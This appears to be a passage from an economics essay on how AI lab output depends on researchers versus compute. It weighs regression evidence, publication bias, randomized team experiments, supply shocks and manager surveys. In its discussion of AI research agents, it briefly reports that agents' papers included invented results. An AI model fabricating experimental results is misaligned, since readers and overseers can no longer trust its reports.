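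The instrumental estimate for raw compute also has a smaller standard error than the ordinary one, 0.31 compared with 0.34. An instrument should normally make the estimate less precise, because it uses only part of the variation in prices, so this is another reason to distrust standard errors computed from four labs.

### Dropping a lab or a few years

Dropping either Anthropic or DeepSeek would hardly change the raw compute estimate, because their weights are tiny. Dropping either DeepMind or OpenAI would still leave it well above 1, at least on the approximate figures above. The finding that compute per employee rose much faster than the relative price therefore doesn't depend on any single lab, although dropping years can change the estimate more.

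A lab's first and last years affect the estimate most, because that is when its relative price is furthest from its average. If the price rose steadily, the first two and last two years of DeepMind's series contain 75% of its price variation. The sample from 2020 on contains only 13% of the price variation in the full panel.

As a result, one unusual observation can change the estimate a lot in the shorter sample. Suppose OpenAI's measured compute for 2024 had been ten times lower because it released a large model in January 2025 instead of December 2024. If the relative price rose 1.7-fold a year, the full-panel estimate would fall only from 2.58 to 2.48, but the estimate using data from 2020 on would fall from 1.49 to 1.15.

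The shorter sample is also less informative than its reported standard error of 0.67 suggests. It has 13% of the full panel's price variation, so if the errors are the same size, its standard error should be about 2.8 times the full panel's, or 0.95. Leaving out the early years lowers the estimate of σ from 2.58 to 1.49, a drop only slightly larger than 0.95. This could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that σ was lower in recent years or that the early data are wrong.

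### Specification search and selective reporting

An economist analyzing this panel can reasonably make different choices about when it should start, how to price compute and whether to control for training compute. Whitfill and Wu's tables contain six estimates for raw compute, from 0.89 to 2.77, and six for frontier experiments, from −0.77 to 0.13. An economist could find a defensible regression to support substitution, complementarity or Cobb–Douglas.

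Trying several versions of a regression and reporting the most striking one, known as specification search, makes false findings much more likely. If σ is really 1 and an economist runs six independent tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one rejects σ = 1 is 26%. With four labs, the usual cutoff of 1.96 wrongly rejects about 14% of the time instead of 5%, under a *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, and the chance of at least one false finding in six tests rises to 61%. Regressions on the same 27 lab-years aren't independent, so the increase would be smaller, but a reader who sees only the chosen result can't correct for it.

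There is little sign that Whitfill and Wu selected convenient results. Someone doing so would probably have left out the impossible negative estimate.

Upward bias is a more serious problem in the wider literature on σ. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from 121 studies, and their average was 0.9. It attributes this high figure to publication bias and two choices of method, which are using differences between countries and omitting the equation that links capital to its price. After correcting for all three, it puts the average at 0.3. According to the Czech National Bank's *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function?*, publication bias raises the average because estimates close to 1 are more likely to get published.

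This matters for AI forecasts that borrow an elasticity from the rest of the economy. With fixed compute and equal weights, unlimited labor could multiply research effort by 512 at σ = 0.9 but by only 1.35 at σ = 0.3. Researchers and compute may substitute for each other more easily than workers and machines do, so 0.3 isn't a good estimate for AI labs. But a value such as 0.7 is a less cautious assumption than it looks if the studies behind it were selected in the same way.

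Economists detect publication bias by comparing many estimates, for example by checking whether the imprecise ones cluster around a popular value. There are far too few estimates for AI research to do this. A preference for σ near 1 could still affect them, because researchers are less likely to look hard for mistakes when a result is unsurprising. The computer-vision estimate, which unscaled units may have forced toward 1, is a possible example.

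### Would more years or more labs help?

Adding data from 2025 and 2026 for all four labs would increase the total price variation by about 75% if the relative price kept rising at the same rate. The standard error would fall by about 25% if the new years' errors were independent of the old ones. With a critical value of 3.18 and an unchanged raw compute estimate, the interval would run from 1.0 to 4.2. Splitting the existing data into quarters would produce 108 observations but help much less, because neighboring quarters at the same lab have nearly the same errors and there would still be only four labs.

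Adding two more years of data would also require a measure of the work done by AI agents, which headcount leaves out. Without one, the estimate could become both more precise and more biased.

More labs would help more, but only if each had a fairly long history. Six additional labs with four years of data each would together have only 13% of the weight in an enlarged panel, so DeepMind and OpenAI would still dominate. A better design would cover the same years for every lab. Ten labs with complete data for 2021–2026 would have nearly 90% as much price variation as the current panel, spread evenly across labs. The critical value would fall from 3.18 to 2.26, and the wild cluster bootstrap would have 1,024 sign patterns instead of 16. Six labs would be enough for the bootstrap to reach the 5% level. However, many of today's labs, such as DeepSeek, didn't exist in 2021, and AI labor would affect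 a larger part of this shorter period.

Even ten labs would not be enough to settle whether σ is above 1 unless it is far above. With data as noisy as they are now, the interval would extend about 1.6 on either side of the estimate. Distinguishing a σ of 1.5 from 1 would take nearly 80 labs, assuming the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of labs. With perfectly accurate records of staff, pay and research compute, just over 20 labs might be enough.

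## Experiments, outside shocks and surveys as better evidence

Even a dataset of 80 labs would contain inputs that the labs chose themselves. In a randomized experiment, the experimenter chooses the inputs. Whitfill and Wu say they plan randomized trials to estimate σ. Ho and Whitfill suggested giving researchers random compute budgets to see how much innovation each budget produces. Cunningham and colleagues want labs to assign teams random amounts of both labor and experimental compute, though they warn that this is expensive.

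### The product test

Suppose a lab randomly assigns its teams to four groups. One keeps its usual resources, one gets twice the researchers, one gets twice the compute, and one gets twice as much of both. Researchers and compute are complements if doubling both raises progress by more than the product of the two separate gains, and substitutes if it raises progress by less. The table assumes equal weights and constant returns to scale.

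| σ | Gain from doubling one input | Product of the two separate gains | Gain from doubling both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.78 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 2.12 | 2 |

Under the CES function, the test gives the right answer for any weights. It also works if researchers duplicate one another's work, because duplication raises all three gains to the same power. But a benchmark with a maximum score would reduce the measured gain most for the group with double of everything, which could make complements look like substitutes.

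Ho and Whitfill's version of the experiment varies only compute, which makes σ harder to estimate. At σ = 0.5, a first doubling of compute raises output by 33% and a second by 20%, while under Cobb–Douglas both doublings raise it by the same percentage. Shrinking percentage gains would suggest complementarity, but a fixed deadline might also cause them at any σ.

Randomizing both inputs removes most of the problems with the existing estimates. Teams with good prospects or unusual talent are equally likely to land in any group, and a boom or a better algorithm affects all four groups. The lab also knows exactly how many people and chips each team has, and the estimate doesn't require price data.

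Noise in measured output remains, and it makes the experiment very large. Let *D* be the log of the gain from doubling both inputs, minus the logs of the two separate gains. At σ = 0.5,

$$D=\ln 2-2\ln\tfrac{4}{3}\approx0.118$$

Suppose log output has a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group, about the same as the unexplained scatter in the computer-vision study. With *n* teams per group, the standard error of *D* is $0.5\sqrt{4/n}=1/\sqrt{n}$. To have an 80% chance of rejecting σ = 1 at the 5% level, *D* must be 2.8 times its standard error, so

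$$n=\left(\frac{2.8}{0.118}\right)^2\approx560$$

That is about 2,250 teams in total, far more than any lab has. Quadrupling the inputs instead of doubling them raises *D* to 0.446 and lowers the requirement to about 40 teams per group. But if the true σ is 0.83, the lower end of Forethought's guess, the experiment needs about 13,000 teams per group if the inputs are doubled and 800 if they are quadrupled.

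A lab could use fewer teams by rotating each one through all four conditions, so that lasting differences between teams cancel out. If those differences account for 80% of the variance in log output, about 110 teams would be enough for the doubling experiment. The drawback is that a team keeps the ideas and code it developed while it had extra chips.

### From a team to a whole lab

Even a perfect experiment on teams would measure substitution within a team, which may differ from substitution across a lab. Suppose one kind of project needs exactly one researcher and four units of compute, and another needs four researchers and one unit. Neither team can substitute researchers for compute. But a lab with five researchers and five units of compute can run one project of each kind, and a lab with eight researchers and two units can run two of the second kind. If the projects are equally valuable,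 the second lab produces as much as the first with three more researchers and three fewer units of compute.

The experiment can also overstate how far researchers can substitute for compute. A team with little compute may do well because it borrows results from teams with more. If the whole lab lost compute, there would be fewer results to borrow.

Experiments on small models also would not show whether useful research has to happen near the frontier. To find out, Ho and Whitfill propose testing how well algorithms that succeed in small training runs work in large ones. This would help measure *x*, which represents how much researchers can learn from smaller runs in the frontier experiments model. They concede that a test at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run, and only a few companies have that much.

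### AI agents as the labor

As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to have randomized both labor and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labor as a cheaper replacement for human teams, and several studies of AI research agents use parts of this design.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three AI agents write 117 computer science papers. They then repeated the topics that require a GPU, replacing the A6000 with a much faster H100, and found no consistent improvement. Because the experimenters chose the chip, an agent's good prospects can't have determined its compute. But they didn't vary labor, so the product test isn't possible. Their conclusion that compute was not the bottleneck is also compatible with strong complementarity. At σ = 0.5 and equal weights, a team whose ratio of compute to labor is ten times the balanced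 level gains only 5% from doubling its compute. The agents may have been in this position, since the main weakness of their papers was poor experimental work, including invented results.

On the labor side, *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) compares two agents that train language models. One used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the other. The extra tokens improved results on easier tests, but on the hardest test, about 14 million extra tokens yielded only one more correct answer, which could be chance. The two agents also worked differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more labor.

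*AIRA_2* (2026) comes closer to a design with two inputs. It models a system's score as a function of the number of agents working in parallel, *N*, and their running time, *t*:

$$P=100\,\frac{g}{g+1},\qquad g=\alpha\,\ln(\gamma t+1)\,\ln(\beta N+1)$$

The parameters α, β and γ are specific to this formula. Time is not the same as experiment compute, and more agents and more time both use up the GPU budget. The formula also fixes the result of the product test, because *g* is a product of two separate terms. Raising both inputs therefore always multiplies *g* by the product of the separate gains, as in Cobb–Douglas. The score *P* has a ceiling of 100, so on that scale the inputs always look like substitutes. The test can be informative about σ only if it is run on the raw results.

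Other studies let the agents decide how much compute to use, which brings back the problem of chosen inputs. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents had up to 1,000 GPU-hours each to train a model, and the correlation between the hours they used and people's ratings of the models was −0.21. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) finds a correlation of +0.55 between budget use and score over 312 runs, comparing only runs with the same agent and model. Neither correlation shows what would happen if an experimenter gave an agent more compute. As *Identical Runs, Different Results* points out, an agent may continue because its search is already going well.

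Existing tools could support a proper experiment. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a research environment in which the experimenter sets an agent's total budget and the agent divides it among generating data, training and evaluation. Setting separate budgets for the agent's own tokens and its experiments instead would allow the four-group design. In *ComputeWise*, Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026) built a simulated GPU that replays recorded training runs, so they could run hundreds of experiments without real chips. That is enough runs for the quadrupling design, but an agent that only sees recorded results can't discover a new algorithm.

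It is unclear how well results from agents would carry over to people. Pakhomov and colleagues found that agents used only 52% of their GPU time for work the answer needed. Better management of the agents could therefore replace some compute, but eliminating all the waste would raise useful work per GPU-hour by a factor of at most 1.9. They also note that the agents' tokens cost almost nothing compared with the GPUs, whereas human researchers are expensive, so the split of spending between research labor and compute in these experiments is very different from a human lab's.

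*Expenditure on Agents* (2026) suggests that returns to spending on agents diminish faster than returns to spending on people. If doubling the agents raised effective labor only 1.4-fold, the product test would still classify the inputs correctly, but *D* would be half as large at σ = 0.5, so the experiment would need four times as many runs.

### Outside shocks to compute supply

If a lab won't run an experiment, an event outside its control may change its compute anyway. Such a shock has to meet several conditions:

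- It changes research compute substantially at some labs and much less at others, since a shortage that hits every lab equally can't be separated from other industry trends.
- Its timing has nothing to do with the labs' prospects or plans.
- It affects the outcome only through compute.

Local opposition to data centers is a promising source of shocks. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American projects were canceled because of it in the first three months of 2026. Residents' objections to a building have little to do with whether a lab has a good research idea. But a lab that loses a site can rent chips elsewhere or cut the compute it uses to serve customers, so an economist would have to show that research compute fell.

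The US export controls of October 2022, which barred sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China, were a larger shock. But they are more likely to be related to labs' prospects, because the government was responding to China's progress in AI. The four-lab panel can't be used to study them either, because its data on DeepSeek, the only Chinese lab, start in 2023, after the controls began.

When a shock limits how many chips a lab can buy, the price-based equation fails because listed prices don't reflect the shortage. An economist can instead compare how much output falls at labs with different mixes of researchers and compute. The table shows the loss in research effort when compute halves and the number of researchers stays the same.

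| σ | Loss at a lab with a balanced mix | Loss at a lab with four times as many researchers per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 44% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 27% | 19% |

If the lab that was already short of compute loses a larger percentage of its output, the inputs are complements. This comparison again needs a good measure of output, and with only a handful of labs, any other difference between them could explain the result.

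The hardest condition to meet is that the shock works only through compute, because a lab that loses chips may also lose researchers. Suppose a shock doubles the price of compute for one lab and σ is 1.2, so the lab cuts compute per researcher by 56%. If a fifth of its researchers then leave for a rival with more chips, and the lab neither replaces them nor cuts its compute further, compute per remaining researcher is only 46% below its old level. The estimated σ is then 0.88, which wrongly implies that researchers and compute are complements rather than substitutes.

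Secrecy can cause the opposite error. A lab under export controls has good reason to hide chips it obtained through intermediaries. In the same example without the departures, if the lab hides a quarter of its compute, the estimate is 1.6. Such a lab may also stop publishing its best work, which would make its measured output fall by more than its real output.

### Asking managers three questions

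The cheapest proposal from Cunningham and colleagues is a survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, twice the compute and the same researchers, and both doubled. These are the same comparisons as in the product test, except that managers would imagine the results.

Suppose a manager answers 1.25 for double labor, 1.20 for double compute and 1.60 for both. The product of the separate gains is 1.50, which is less than 1.60, so the inputs are complements. To get a value for σ, let λ again allow for duplicated work. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort, so $2^{\lambda}=1.60$ and λ is 0.68. Raising the other two answers to the power 1/λ turns them into gains in research effort, 1.39 and 1.31. With ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, the CES function then requires

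$$1.39^{\rho}+1.31^{\rho}=1+2^{\rho}$$

Apart from ρ = 0, which satisfies the equation whatever the answers are, the solution is ρ = −0.81, or σ of about 0.55.

If the manager had answered 1.35 for double labor instead of 1.25, the product would be 1.62 and σ would be about 1.2. Few people can predict the effect of doubling a staff to within ten percentage points. Averaging managers' answers helps if their errors are independent. If each answer's logarithm has a standard error of 0.1, about 57 managers would be enough to distinguish 1.50 from 1.60 with 80% power.

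A survey that asks managers to imagine a change in inputs avoids the problems with price data and headcounts, and the imagined change doesn't depend on a lab's prospects. But managers formed their beliefs by watching labs in which staff, compute and algorithms all improved together, so their answers may be biased in the same way as a regression on those data. Many managers also share the same experience, and averaging their answers doesn't remove shared errors. Agreement between a survey and a price-based estimate wouldn't be strong confirmation either, because managers' beliefs also determine how labs divide their budgets.

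Exaggeration doesn't necessarily bias the estimate of σ. Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. If managers exaggerate the logs of all three gains by the same proportion, the error changes the estimate of λ but not that of σ.

The estimate is biased if managers exaggerate some answers more than others. A manager who wants a bigger budget may overstate what extra researchers or extra chips would achieve on their own, which biases the estimate toward substitution. A manager who assumes that doubling a lab's size doubles its progress, forgetting about duplicated work, would answer 2 instead of 1.60 for doubling both inputs. With the other answers at 1.25 and 1.20, σ would then fall from 0.55 to 0.27. That mistake seems easy to make, so a survey should ask managers to think through doubling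 both inputs in particular detail.

### Borrowing an estimate from another industry

Until someone runs an experiment, forecasters can use an elasticity estimated outside AI research. They usually choose Oberfield and Raval's 0.7 for manufacturing. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) gives their range as 0.5 to 0.7, with the caution that it concerns traditional capital, not AI.

Researchers at Epoch AI defended borrowing estimates from other industries in a passage that Forethought's note quotes. They knew of no good estimate for AI research, but argued that complementarity is common elsewhere in the economy and that this should inform expectations about AI research. Manufacturing data also cover far more firms than AI data do, and they don't depend on guesses about which chips OpenAI was renting. A borrowed estimate therefore avoids the problems of having only four labs and poor data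 on them, but biased technical change and selective publication affect research on manufacturing too.

The argument against borrowing estimates from manufacturing is that research may differ in ways that matter for σ. Forethought's note argues that a washing machine factory has no clear equivalent of running a smaller experiment, and that estimates from industry measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey it cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. A lab may also have several ways to improve its models, including some that need few large experiments, so it could switch to whichever uses scarce compute best.

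According to Forethought's note, most studies measure how output responds within about a year, and estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. The note cites a hypothesis by the economist Charles Jones that firms can't make good use of a sudden influx of workers at first, but later invent production methods that suit the new mix of inputs. It suggests that fast AI researchers might reorganize a lab in days or weeks, so the long-run value would soon apply. That seems optimistic if reorganizing research requires slow experiments.

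These objections mostly imply a σ above 0.7 but don't establish how far above, so the borrowed figure is better as a starting point than as an estimate. Suppose a forecaster starts from 0.7 and updates on the raw compute estimate of 2.58, accepting its standard error of 0.66 and ignoring its possible biases. If the forecaster thinks σ for AI research typically differs from the manufacturing value by 0.3, the combined estimate is 1.02. If the typical difference is 0.6, it is 1.55.
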